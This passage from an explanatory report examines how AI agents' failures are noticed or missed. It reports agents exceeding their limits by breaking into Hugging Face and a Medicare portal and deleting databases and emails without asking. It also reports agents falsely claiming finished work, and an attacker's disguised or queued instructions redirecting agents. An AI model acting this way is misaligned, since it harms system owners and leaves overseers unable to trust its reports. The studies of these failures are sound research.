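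| Anthropic's tests, earliest incidents | April | By 24 July (85–114 days) | 24 July (85–114 days) | From 27 July (88–117 days) | 30 July (91–120 days) |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August (54 days) | By 12 August (54 days) | 10 September (83 days) | 24 September (97 days) |
| Gemini | May | By September | By September | – | September (93–152 days) |

The discoveries in the Anthropic and Medicare rows depended on the one in the Hugging Face row. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and published it, which let OpenAI match it to the credentials OpenAI's agents had taken. OpenAI's announcement then prompted Anthropic's review, and OpenAI's search of its old runs turned up the Medicare intrusion. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, Anthropic would have had no announcement to react to on 21 July, and its April incidents might still be unnoticed in unread transcripts.

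The dates of discovery are a poor measure of how long such intrusions normally stay hidden. Anthropic found its incidents within two days of starting to look, and could presumably have found the earliest ones in April or May. It found them later mostly because it had no particular reason to search before then.

### What a user would have noticed

Services Australia and two of the organizations in Anthropic's review noticed nothing, which counts against the strong form of the claim. These three intrusions may not all have been severe, though, especially the one at Services Australia, where the files were not very sensitive. Hugging Face did notice its intrusion, which was probably the most extensive. It may have noticed because of the intrusion's size, but it also had AI tools that helped it detect intruders, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of severity alone.

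None of these cases involved users, so strictly they can't refute a claim about users. The models also ran without some of the protections in released products. Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked what its models did, and OpenAI says its product safeguards would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Those are the developers' own assessments, but they are a reason not to assume that agents in everyday use break into other people's systems as readily.

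A user might not have noticed the break-in, though. Suppose a health researcher in Melbourne had given an agent the question about skin medicines. She might have received a figure taken from the government's own files, and it might well have been correct. Unless the agent told her how it got the figure, or she read its commands, she would have had no reason to suspect anything. She would probably have used the figure in her paper and cited Medicare.

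## Failures that users, tests and agents missed

Most of the failures described so far became public because somebody noticed a dead website, a card alert or an intruder. Researchers have also collected failures more systematically. The developer of one agent system wrote up the silent failures he found in it over eight weeks. Other researchers planted faults for agents to find, measured agents' finished work, or had a model search ordinary chats for mistakes.

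### A personal assistant with 4,286 tests

Wei Wu, an independent researcher, runs a personal assistant on a single Mac. He built it on OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. The user messages the assistant through WhatsApp and Discord, and about 40 scheduled jobs run in the background, including a nightly search for patterns in saved notes. The system has 4,286 unit tests and 827 "governance checks", which test whether it follows rules Wu has written, such as never letting error messages end up among the data.

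Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system was failing while every automatic indicator looked normal. A person reading the assistant's output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, for example by noticing that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis had never arrived. Unit tests caught almost none.

Wu admits that the result for unit tests partly reflects how the incidents were selected, because a fault that the tests caught would never have become a silent incident. The tests may have stopped hundreds of other faults. Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the governance checks that existed at the time could have caught them. None could have done so fully, and two could have given a partial warning. This result has the same bias. In 12 of the 15 incidents, the checks failed because nobody had thought to check for that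 kind of problem. Wu then added checks that he judged would at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring.

For months, 67 checks ran an empty piece of code, which the system counted as a pass. Wu's team discovered this only when they deliberately broke a rule to test a new check and the check still passed.

### Thirteen hours without a reply

In one incident, the agent finished dealing with an alert and saved a note that the task was complete. It happened to name the file `HEARTBEAT.md`, a name that OpenClaw reserves. If that file contains anything, OpenClaw instructs the model to reply with a fixed acknowledgment whenever nothing needs attention. Another part of the system removes this acknowledgment from outgoing messages. For 13 hours, the model answered every message from the user with the acknowledgment, so the user received nothing.

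Every component was working as designed, so no check failed. But anyone who wrote to the assistant during those hours could have seen that it wasn't answering. Wu doesn't say when the first message went unanswered or how the user interpreted the silence. If the user realized within an hour or two that something was wrong, the failure was loud by the usual definition, and much of the 13 hours was spent finding the cause. Wu has since blocked the agent from writing to the file.

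The longest incident lasted 60 days. Backups to an external drive kept failing because macOS was blocking scheduled jobs from using the drive. Wu's team tested and rejected six explanations, including a disconnected disk and wrong file ownership, before finding the blocked attempts in the operating system's log. macOS was also blocking the diagnostic tools, so they returned empty results, which the team's software recorded as normal.

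It is unclear how much of the 60 days passed before anyone noticed the failure. The team spent several weeks testing explanations, so it knew about the problem for at least that long, and Wu elsewhere calls the whole episode a "60-day investigation". An agent didn't cause the failure, and the same thing could have happened to any backup script. But failed backups are easy to overlook because nothing in daily use depends on them, as Grigorev discovered at DataTalks.Club.

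### How the errors stayed hidden

Wu sorted the 22 incidents into five classes according to what kept people from seeing the error.

| What hid the error | Incidents | Example | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The live computer behaved differently from the test computer | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A monitoring script crashed on an invalid character and stayed down for a week | Hours to weeks |
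| The code relied on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran for five days without its filter | Days |
| Software discarded the error or its cause | 5 | An alert gave only "502: Bad Gateway" for two days, when the cause was a used-up free quota | Hours to days |
| A model turned the error into believable text | 4 | A digest reported a crisis that had not happened | Hours to days |
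| Someone skipped a step, or a diagnostic tool failed | 8 | Nobody added a finished job to the schedule, so it never ran | Up to 60 days |

These classes also include failures that someone noticed. In the "Bad Gateway" case, a person received the alert and could tell that something had failed, but not why. Wu counts the failure as silent because the alert contained nothing the person could act on.

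The invented crisis is the least familiar kind of failure, because ordinary software rarely writes news. A nightly job uses a model to extract the main signals from about 290 notes and then connect them. One night a malformed character broke a request, the server returned an error, and a logging mistake saved the error messages where the signals should have been. Given a list of "Bad JSON" errors, the model wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to the user as a routine digest. Agents did break into Hugging Face, but more than a month later. Wu doesn't report how long it took anyone to realize that the crisis was invented.

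The digest looked finished, and a reader who didn't follow Hugging Face closely would have had little reason to doubt it. A missing digest would at least have given the reader a reason to investigate.

Wu's figures come from one system with an unusually attentive owner, who set aside 30 minutes a week to read its output. Someone who only skimmed the digests would probably have found fewer failures, and later. Wu and Anthropic's Claude, which helped build the system, classified the incidents themselves, and Claude also drafted the paper.

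Wu has tried to automate part of the reading by having a model criticize the previous day's output each day. It has found real faults, including an invented claim and two bugs in its own code, but it has also wrongly reported that a complete text was cut off.

### Faults planted for agents to find

Wu could count only the failures that somebody eventually found. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, published in October 2026, Obada Kraishan of Texas Tech University avoided this limit by planting a known number of faults. The study tested six models on 24 tasks in simulated software, such as a file system, a trading account and a travel booking service.

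In most runs, one tool failed once. Three of the four faults produced an explicit error: the tool timed out, was no longer available, or rejected a request because one of its settings had been renamed. With the fourth, the tool appeared to work but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20 to 60% or a list with an item missing. A fifth set of runs had no planted fault. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and analyzed 1,694, leaving out those in which the fault never occurred, usually because the agent hadn't used the affected tool.

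A separate model read the tool's result and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The model was not told whether there was a fault.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% |

The agents responded to the three explicit errors at almost the same rate, although each required a different remedy. This suggests they were reacting mainly to the error message itself. To notice a wrong value, an agent has to compare it with something else, such as an earlier result or the size of the fuel tank it is filling.

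The 58.8% probably overstates how often the agents spotted the wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of the trials where the result was correct, so some of their reports after a wrong value may have been unrelated to it. If they reported problems needlessly at the same rate in both kinds of trial, they spotted the wrong value about 44% of the time. Both figures are rough because there were only 24 tasks. The uncertainty range for the 58.8% runs from about 46% to 71%.

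An agent can't report a fault it hasn't noticed. Suppose the furniture shop has six sofas of one model in stock, but the inventory tool returns nine. The agent accepts a hotel's order for eight and tells the owner that everything is in stock. Even a perfectly honest agent would send this message, because nothing in the text it is working from shows that the count is wrong. The owner will probably discover the shortage when someone goes to load the van.

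An agent can't report damage it hasn't noticed. The agent that wiped a developer's Supabase database in July 2026 reportedly stopped to check for damage before telling him what it had done. If it had skipped the check, it might have carried on with the next task.

In Kraishan's experiment, the wrong values did little measurable damage to the simulated systems. About 60% of the trials with a wrong value ended in the same state as a fault-free run, while two fault-free runs matched each other 63% of the time. But the fault changed only the value the agent received, not the underlying records. An agent that received the wrong bank balance could therefore report it to its user without changing the account, and a later check of the account would find nothing wrong.

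Kraishan also tried telling two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly whether each result was what they expected. This made no clear difference, as they noticed 59.6% of the wrong values with the instruction and 60.6% without it. "Reasoning" models work through a problem at length before acting, but the share of all faults they noticed was 9 percentage points lower than for the ordinary versions of the same models.

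The other models came from the DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. None of the six was among the newest in October 2026, and stronger models might notice more. The judging model's labels were also imperfect, matching Kraishan's own reading in 86% of the trials he checked. It labelled a fault as missed if the agent noticed it but didn't mention it, though the distinction makes little difference to a user who relies on the agent's messages.

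The planted faults were also the tools' mistakes, whereas in the SaaStr and PocketOS deletions the tools did what the agents asked. When a tool accurately confirms a mistaken deletion, its reply contains no wrong value to notice. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often agents notice their own mistakes.

### Finished work that was wrong

An agent usually has a last chance to catch its own mistake before it declares the job finished. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) compared such declarations with exact measurements. Agents designed mechanical parts, such as a washer or a stepped shaft, by writing code that produces a 3D shape. A program measured each shape against the written specification, including the size and position of every hole. Four models attempted 13 tasks three times each, which gave 156 attempts for each way of working.

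In the simplest version, the model wrote its code once and was not shown the result. It reported the task finished in 153 of the 156 attempts. In 33 of those, the code produced no valid shape, which an engineer would discover on trying to open the part. In another 22, the shape was valid and would display normally but failed at least one requirement. Only these 22 count as silent failures in the study.

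In a second version, the agents received measurements of their shapes and could not declare a part finished until they had seen the measurements of its final design. The number of silent failures fell to 5 of 156. In a third version, the agents received the same kind of measurements but could change the design and declare it finished without measuring it again. There were 14 silent failures in that version.

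The drop from 22 to 5 is unlikely to be due to chance, but how much of it came from the rule about measuring the final design is less certain. The difference between 14 and 5 is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and one of the four models had slightly more silent failures with the rule than without it. For two of the models, the runs without the rule also took place three months after the runs with it.

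Seeing the measurements didn't always prevent failures. One part needed a hole through its full 30-millimeter length, but the hole stopped at 15. Unlike the agent selling sofas, this agent had the correct information. Its last message noted that the hole was only half as long as required, but still reported that the part was done. A user who read the whole message would have learned of the defect, but software that looked only for the word "DONE" would have accepted the part.

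The wrong parts had large errors, typically a missing recess or a hole in the wrong place, so every verdict stayed the same when the researchers halved all the permitted deviations. But they didn't measure how often engineers would notice such errors in everyday work, and they accept that a later inspection would reliably catch parts with the wrong outer dimensions.

The measuring program had missed errors too. After an engineering review, the researchers made its checks stricter, remeasured 519 stored attempts and found 17 silent failures that the first version had passed. One specification, for an L-shaped bracket, was ambiguous. Excluding it, the comparison is 16 silent failures in 144 attempts against 2 in 144, so the improvement remains. Thirteen tasks are too few to estimate a failure rate for engineering work in general.

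Customer service agents also make false claims of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* compares the agents' final messages with the databases they were supposed to update. The agents failed in 1,730 simulated conversations, and in 616 of them (36%) they told the customer that the job was done. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but only 3% for telecom tasks, in which the simulated customer could check the result independently. That check may explain the difference, though the telecom tasks differed in other ways too.

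*Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) gives a higher figure for a system that operates ordinary computer programs through the screen. The system reported success in 111 of the 125 tasks it failed. These figures aren't general failure rates, because they count only failed tasks, and researchers often choose difficult tasks.

Sometimes an agent claims success even though it has already received evidence that it failed. In the robot tasks of *RUIBench* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code claimed success in 82.1% of its failed attempts, and OpenAI's Codex did so in 70.9%. The researchers then gave a fresh model only the final images that the agents had received. It recognized about 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. The agents might have caught those failures by looking at the images again.

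Damage can also build up over many small edits. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave models editing tasks that can be undone exactly. For example, a model might split a ledger into files by type of expense and then merge them, which should restore the original. After 20 such steps, the three best models had lost about 25% of the content on average, as measured by a score that weights the parts of a document by importance. The models in the main experiment had no tools. In a smaller test, four models with basic tools did slightly worse.

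Laban and colleagues didn't test whether a document's owner would notice the damage. Whether they noticed would probably depend on what was lost. A missing page is obvious to anyone who opens the file, but a missing $40 payment among 300 entries might not be, especially if the owner looks only at the latest change.

### Users who gave no sign

Potts and Sudhof studied 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. A model flagged 62,557 of them as failures and sorted these by how the user reacted.

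| How the user reacted | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no overt sign of a problem | 49,368 | 79% |
| Reacted, for example with a correction or complaint | 7,632 | 12% |
| Reacted to one problem but not to another | 5,557 | 9% |

The 79% includes users who saw a mistake but said nothing. Chat logs can't separate them from users who missed it, although a survey could.

The invisible share was 50% in conversations where the user wrote more than once, but that isn't the share of failures users missed either. Some people write a second message because they have noticed a mistake, so noticed failures are probably overrepresented in these conversations.

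The labels may be less reliable than they appear. Claude Opus 4.6 didn't read the conversations when deciding which had failed. It used a list of features that three models had tagged beforehand, such as "user corrects AI" or "factual error". GPT-5.4, using the same list, reached the same verdict in 94% of cases. When the two models judged from the conversations alone, their agreement fell to 86%. Both figures compare one model with another, so they can't show whether people would have agreed with either.

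Models can also be poor at recognizing failures that look like success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested five models as judges of the customer service conversations, and none did much better than guessing. They tended to rate an agent as successful if it ended confidently. If Claude Opus 4.6 had the same weakness, it would have missed some of the most convincing failures, and the true number of invisible failures would be higher. It could also have flagged answers that the users were happy with, which would make the true number lower.

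The conversations are old, so Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 with a single user message and had four newer models answer them: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, and the Opus and Sonnet versions of Anthropic's Claude 4.6. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures again counted as invisible.

The drop suggests that newer models make far fewer mistakes on these requests, although Claude Opus 4.6 was partly grading its own answers and may have missed its own errors. We can learn almost nothing about users from the invisible share in this rerun, because no user saw the new answers. A high invisible share can also occur alongside far fewer invisible failures. At a failure rate below 10%, 1,000 conversations would contain fewer than 100 invisible failures even if every failure were invisible, whereas the older models failed 417 times per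 1,000.

The share of failures that go unnoticed could be higher or lower for agents than for chatbots. A chatbot's wrong answer is on the user's screen, while an agent's mistake may be in a file that nobody opens. But an agent's mistake sometimes takes down a website, which people are more likely to notice than a wrong answer that breaks nothing by itself.

Users' ability to check an answer may matter too. Among the ten most common subjects in the conversations, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. Potts and Sudhof suggest that programmers can often spot mistakes and are willing to tell the chatbot about them. Someone asking about the history of their village may have no quick way to check the answer.

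## What made failures noticeable, and whether severity did

People noticed some of these failures within minutes and others only after months. Fourteen cases have enough public detail to compare. Several of the delays in the table are estimates.

| Case | Effect | How someone noticed | Delay | Who noticed | Did the agent speak up unprompted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr | Database emptied | Ordinary use of the app | Probably hours | The founder | Apparently only about missing data |
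| PocketOS | Production database deleted | Unknown | Perhaps under 10 minutes | The founder | Unknown |
| DataTalks.Club | Website and database deleted | The site wouldn't load | Minutes | The owner | No |
| Summer Yue's inbox | Emails deleted | She was watching the agent | A few minutes at most | The user | Unclear |
| Supabase database | 22 tables emptied | The agent's message, the empty tables or both | Minutes | The developer | Yes, by his account |
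| Kiro | Cost page down for 13 hours | Undisclosed | Under 13 hours | Presumably Amazon's engineers | Unknown |
| Eggs | $31.43 charge | Card alert | Minutes | The user | Yes, but the alert came first |
| Bikini | Store credit spent | The shop's email | Unknown | The user | Unknown |
| Keyboard sale | Home address given to a buyer | The buyer turned up | Within a day | The user | Apparently not |
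| DN42 scan | Large cloud bill | Card charges | About a day | The owner | To outsiders, at least |
| Hugging Face | Credentials and private code taken | The company's detection tools | 0–4 days | The victim | None known |
| Anthropic's tests, earliest incidents | Access to real organizations' systems | Review of transcripts | 85–114 days | The developer | None known |
| Medicare portal | Non-public files retrieved | Review of old runs | 54 days | The developer | None known |
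| Email-drafting agent | Unneeded entries in a logging table | The entries stopped when its access changed | Two months | The developer | Apparently not |

Agents were rarely the first to reveal a failure. The Supabase agent may have been the first to reveal its own, but the evidence is its user's account. Wang and colleagues write that Replit's agent "reported itself", but the admission they quote closely follows the wording of Lemkin's question, as reported by Tom's Hardware, so the agent was probably answering him. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the PocketOS agent also confessed only "when asked to explain itself".

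### Four possible explanations

The deletions suggest that people notice when something they regularly use disappears. Lemkin's app, Grigorev's website and Crane's software all depended on the deleted databases. Grigorev's website didn't depend on his backups, and he noticed they were gone only when he needed one.

People noticed many failures in which nothing disappeared. Operator deleted nothing when it bought the eggs for Fowler, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face copied its code without removing it. Something can also disappear and attract little attention. Amazon's cost page was down for 13 hours, and the company says no customer asked about it.

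Omissions are even easier to overlook. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) is about detecting failures in which an agent leaves a task incomplete without causing an error message or a delay. Most of the failures in its collection are omissions of this kind. A furniture shop owner whose agent deletes her unpaid invoices will find an empty folder, but if the agent sends only ten of eleven payment reminders, nothing will be missing from any place she would look.

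A second possibility is that sudden effects are easier to notice than gradual ones. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. The Medicare intrusion was also short, apparently about an hour, but OpenAI didn't find it for almost eight weeks. Wang and colleagues describe a financial company's agent that exported 45,000 customer records in response to a request disguised as routine administration. Nobody had to approve the export, and the company's system logged it only after the data had left. The export was sudden, but the company still had all its records afterward.

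People also noticed some slower failures. The DN42 owner's costs built up over a day until the card charges revealed them. Yue's agent was deleting emails for at least several minutes, and she noticed because she was watching. Speed seems to make a failure easier to notice only when the failure affects something a person is looking at or about to use.

Third, the signal might need to come from outside the agent, such as from a bank, a shop or a broken website. This fits most of the quickly noticed cases, but Yue learned of the deletions from the agent's own messages, and the Supabase developer may be another exception. An outside signal still works when the agent doesn't know it has made a mistake, which matters because the agents in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* treated only 58.8% of plausible wrong values as a problem.

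Outside signals don't help if the people who receive them misread them. A software registry removed the malicious package within about an hour, but Anthropic didn't connect the package to its model until July. OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after an alert in June.

The fourth possibility, that people notice a failure when they can connect it to an agent, does not hold as a general rule. Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before it knew whose agents were responsible. Conversely, the developer at the two-person company with the email-drafting agent knew exactly what the agent was for and still missed two months of unneeded log entries.

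The connection to the agent does matter when an effect looks innocent, as Fowler's egg charge might have looked on a statement weeks later. It also affects which failures people attribute to agents. Wang and colleagues mention an agent that removed another member from a gym's waiting list while exploring the booking system, then reported that it couldn't restore the member's place. The member might have noticed losing the place but had little reason to suspect a stranger's software.

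None of the four conditions is necessary or sufficient. In the quickly noticed cases, somebody encountered the effect soon after it happened and knew enough to recognize it as wrong. Fowler saw a purchase on his phone and knew he hadn't made it. The developer with the email-drafting agent could have opened the logging table at any time, but might not have known which entries belonged there.

That explanation is close to the definition of a loud failure, so it would be surprising if these cases contradicted it. It is more useful before anything goes wrong, when a shop owner can ask how often anybody opens a particular file and whether that person would recognize a wrong entry. If the answer is "once a year" or "probably not", she shouldn't expect to notice an agent's mistake there, however serious it is.

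### When a bigger failure is easier to notice

More severe outages tend to be more noticeable. A larger outage is worse partly because it interrupts more people, and the people it interrupts notice it.

Exposing more records doesn't make a flaw easier to notice, because an app can look the same to its users however many records it exposes. Wang and colleagues describe a flaw at Lovable, a service that builds apps from users' descriptions. Its agent wrote an access check with the logic reversed, which let in people it should have blocked and blocked people it should have let in. Somebody might have noticed the wrongly blocked users, but nothing in the process of building and publishing the apps caught the flaw. More than 170 apps went live with it, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

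A purchase falls between the two. People are more likely to question a charge of $3,000 than one of $3, but only if they see the charge. If a comparison mixes these kinds of harm, severe failures could therefore appear easier to notice, harder to notice or neither, depending on how many of each kind it includes.

### What experienced users expect

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of severity and noticeability. It covers "delegation failures", in which an agent does a job in a way its user didn't expect or want, such as by ignoring an instruction, claiming to have done something it hasn't, or running for hours without progress. A job can succeed and still involve such a failure. The paper excludes cases where the agent wasn't good enough at the task.

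To find out what kinds of failure occur, Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They developed 23 categories by reading a sample by hand and using a language model to look for kinds they had missed. They then used the model to search the whole collection and found 4,367 posts that described at least one failure. The model was usually right when it labeled something a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a test sample.

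In July and August 2026, 73 people who regularly used agents completed a survey. Each was assigned five of the 23 categories, and for each category they read a definition and a short story based on Reddit posts. They said whether they had experienced that kind of failure, then rated from 1 to 5 how serious it was and how easy it was to notice. Between 14 and 17 people rated each category.

Participants tended to rate the categories they considered more severe as harder to notice. They gave the highest severity ratings to agents bypassing security controls (an average of 4.24) and exposing information (4.14). Asking for unnecessary permission scored only 1.93, and it is easy to notice because the agent keeps interrupting the user with questions.

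Mittal and colleagues measured the relationship with Spearman's rho, which compares two rankings. A value of +1 means that the rankings are identical, −1 means that one is the exact reverse of the other, and 0 means that they have no overall tendency to agree or disagree. If no items are tied, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's positions in the two rankings. Suppose we rank five categories from most to least severe, and again from easiest to hardest to notice. The two lists are identical except that the first and last categories have swapped places. Those two categories each have a difference of 4, and the others have a difference of 0. The squared differences add up to 32, so ρ is 1 − 192/120, or −0.6.

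For the 23 categories, Mittal and colleagues found a rho of −0.61, a fairly strong tendency that still allows exceptions. In the five-category example, the three middle categories follow the opposite pattern, with the more severe ones easier to notice. If severity and noticeability were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance in only about 2 of 1,000 comparisons. The size of the correlation is much less certain. By a rough calculation, with only 23 categories it could be anywhere from about −0.8 to −0.25, and the small number of people who rated each category adds further uncertainty.

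### Why the correlation doesn't settle the question

The participants rated how easily people notice these failures, but nobody measured whether people noticed them. About half of the evaluations (187 of 365) came from people who said they had experienced that kind of failure, and they could only report failures they had eventually noticed. For the rest, participants had to imagine how noticeable the failure would be, and in 64 of those evaluations they didn't think it would happen in their work at all.

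People who had experienced a failure also rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who merely found it plausible. A category that few people have experienced will therefore tend to look both severe and hard to notice. Only 1 of 14 raters had experienced an exposure of information, and only 5 of 17 had seen an agent bypass security. This unfamiliarity may explain some of the correlation between how severe a failure seems and how hard it is to notice. But raters could be unfamiliar with these failures because they are hard to notice. Agents may have bypassed their security without their realizing it.

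People may also judge a failure severe because it is hard to notice. An agent that exposes customers' addresses for a year does more harm than one that exposes them for an hour, so rating a hidden failure as more severe is reasonable. Mittal and colleagues favor this direction, writing that noticeability affects perceived severity. If they are right, the correlation may show only that people worry about damage that continues unseen, and it doesn't show that failures which do more damage at the start are harder to notice.

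Severity also meant different things to different people. One participant threw away an agent's changes and redid the work by hand, but called the failure only "slightly serious". Someone else might have rated the same failure a 4.

Finally, the correlation compares different kinds of failure, such as excessive flattery and bypassed security, so it can't show whether people notice severe failures more easily than mild ones of the same kind. They might notice large deletions more often than small ones even if severe kinds of failure are harder to notice overall.

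The study is therefore some evidence against the weak form of the claim, that people notice severe errors more often than mild ones. At the least, experienced users don't expect this to be true. A stronger test would be to plant failures of known severity in people's real work and record which ones they noticed.

### Acting without asking

The participants rated "under-escalation" as more severe and harder to notice than average, which seems to contradict the famous cases. Mittal and colleagues use the term for an agent taking an important or hard-to-reverse step when it should have asked for permission, and their examples include deleting files and database tables. The deletions at SaaStr and PocketOS clearly fit, as does the incident with Yue's inbox, and people noticed all three quickly.

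Under-escalation can be both severe and hard to notice because it includes everything an agent does without asking, and most of that may be much less visible than a deletion. In the story that Mittal and colleagues published for this category, an agent uploads unreviewed changes to a hobby programming project. The user has to undo some work and describes the episode as frustrating but not catastrophic. Another of their stories, in which the user refreshes a page and discovers within minutes that a production database has been wiped, illustrates a different category, departing from an agreed plan. Someone rating under-escalation may therefore have based its severity on the deletions in the definition and its noticeability on a less visible example.

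Suppose agents take 100 actions without asking. Four of them delete production databases, and people notice all four at once. The other 96 include installing programs, changing settings and uploading files, and people notice 16 of those. People then notice every deletion but only 20% of the 100 actions. News reports would probably cover the four deletions and very few of the other 96 actions.

People can also notice the damage without noticing that the agent failed to ask. Lemkin found that a database was missing, and only then learned what the agent had done.

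### Why Reddit posts don't show which failures are common

Mittal and colleagues also used the survey to check whether Reddit posts reflect people's experience. They ranked the failure categories by how often each appeared in posts and by the share of raters who had experienced it. The two rankings were almost unrelated (rho = 0.031).

Before reading any stories, the 73 participants were asked to recall a time when an agent had failed them. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and their answers covered only 14 of the 23 categories. Nobody mentioned an agent being too flattering or apologetic, although 13 of the 16 people who rated that category said they had experienced it. They probably noticed it at the time but didn't think it worth mentioning.

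This comparison measures how many people have ever experienced a failure, not how often it happens per task. Someone whose agent ignored one instruction in a year counts the same as someone whose agent ignores one every morning. The participants were also heavy users, and almost half worked in software engineering, while Reddit posters may use agents differently. Still, many angry posts about deleted databases are weak evidence that agents often delete databases.

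### How long other AI failures stayed hidden

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) collected documented incidents instead of opinions. It covers 36 public incidents from court records, regulators, companies and the press, along with 14 invented ones based on patterns in businesses. Of the public incidents, 19 (53%) were "silent", meaning no monitoring alert went off and somebody discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

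The median detection time differed greatly by type of failure. It was 2 hours for failures of the servers and other infrastructure that run a model, and none of the four public cases was silent. It was 30 days for failures of the tests and monitoring themselves, and all five were silent. The medians for the other types ranged from two to five days. This fits the pattern in the agent cases, since a server that stops responding interrupts people and a faulty test usually doesn't.

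The 53% figure is less informative than it looks, because the "silent" label seems to depend mainly on whether an alert went off. Bajaj's definition of "silent" includes discovery weeks or months later, but the median detection time across the public incidents was 72 hours. If more than half of them had taken weeks to discover, the median would have been weeks as well. A failure that a customer complained about within an hour could still count as silent in this collection.

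Bajaj also treats the five monitoring failures as silent by definition. Without them, the share of silent incidents falls to 14 of 31, or 45%. Bajaj calls the result robust because adding the 14 invented incidents barely changes it, but invented incidents aren't evidence of how often real ones are silent. A second engineer labeled 20 incidents and agreed with Bajaj on the type of failure every time, but that doesn't show whether they would have agreed on which ones were silent.

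Many of the incidents don't involve agents. One involves the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which began operating in 1999, and another involves a lawyer who submitted court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Incidents that reach a court or a regulator have usually done serious harm. About four in five of those in the collection were of high or critical severity, which leaves few mild ones for comparison. The collection shows that serious AI failures can fail to trigger automatic alerts, but not whether severity makes failures easier or harder to notice.

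### Noticing in time to act

A failure can be easy to notice but impossible to stop. Wang and colleagues divided their 695 incidents by how much the AI system did on its own. In the 453 low-autonomy incidents, a person was involved in each step, as in a conversation with a chatbot. In the other 242, the system took the lead, and people mainly assigned the task, approved a proposal or looked at the result. The researchers then sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, several of which concern what people could see, stop or undo. An incident could belong to more than one kind.

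| What went wrong for people | Low autonomy (453) | High autonomy (242) |
|---|---|---|
| They couldn't see what the system was doing | 19 | 19 |
| Nobody noticed an error before it affected later steps or people | 114 | 38 |
| The failure was visible, but there was no time to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| They tried to stop it or take over, and failed | 25 | 17 |
| They couldn't undo or repair the result | 22 | 20 |

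High-autonomy and low-autonomy incidents differ most in the share of failures that were visible too late, which is about 22% for high-autonomy incidents and 1% for low-autonomy ones. At PocketOS, for example, the deletion took nine seconds, which left nobody time to intervene. Approving each step gives a person a chance to prevent a deletion that someone checking only the result could at best discover quickly.

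Errors that went unnoticed until they had spread are less common in the high-autonomy group, at 16% against 25%. These are counts of reported incidents, so they don't show that people notice autonomous agents' errors more reliably. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly more recent, so some of the differences may come from newer products or from what journalists chose to cover.

The individual cases show more clearly how autonomy changes a failure. In a conversation, the hidden part may be a single action. An Alexa speaker recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to the husband's employee, and the couple found out when the employee told them. With a more autonomous agent, a series of actions can be hidden, including ones it hasn't taken yet. An attacker queued instructions for an agent that traded cryptocurrency, and nobody saw them until about $106,200 had left the wallet.

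Users also can't always stop an agent the same way they give it instructions. Yue could start a task from her phone but had to reach her computer to end it, and Wang and colleagues report that she lost more than 200 emails.

Whether an action can be undone depends on what it leaves behind. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the user can ignore it or ask again. But when Google's Antigravity agent tried to clear one project's temporary files, it deleted everything on a section of the user's disk, using a command that bypassed the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the files mostly failed.

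Wang and colleagues argue that these limits depend on how people set up an agent as well as on the model. If Operator had only been able to report prices, Fowler would have received a list of egg prices instead of a delivery. The two databases Wang and colleagues used don't record how much autonomy an agent had, whether anyone had to approve its actions or whether the result could be undone. Researchers who want to know which setups give people enough time to react have to reconstruct those details from news reports, which often leave them out.

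## What public cases can and cannot say about silent failures

Before an agent's failure can appear in an incident database, someone has to notice it, connect it to an agent and make it public. Obvious failures meet these conditions far more often than silent ones. The public record could therefore look much the same whether silent failures were rare or common.

### How a failure becomes public

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages a failure must pass through to enter a database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture by the database, and a check that the report fits the database's scope.

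*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that errors surface quickly in software engineering, where a program can check the output, while legal work needs a qualified practitioner to assess it. This may help explain why so many public cases involve coding agents, though programmers' heavy use of agents probably matters too.

Several cases stalled at a later stage, at least for a while. For two months, the public couldn't attribute Amazon's December 2025 outage to Kiro, and the company hasn't disclosed its postmortem. Records also have to survive, and the Reddit post about 48,218 deleted files had disappeared by the time a journalist wrote about it.

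As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found laws requiring AI incident reports only in the European Union, California and, from 2027, New York. The two American laws apply to a handful of leading AI developers and don't require them to publish their reports. A furniture shop whose agent wiped its orders would probably not have to report the failure under any of these laws.

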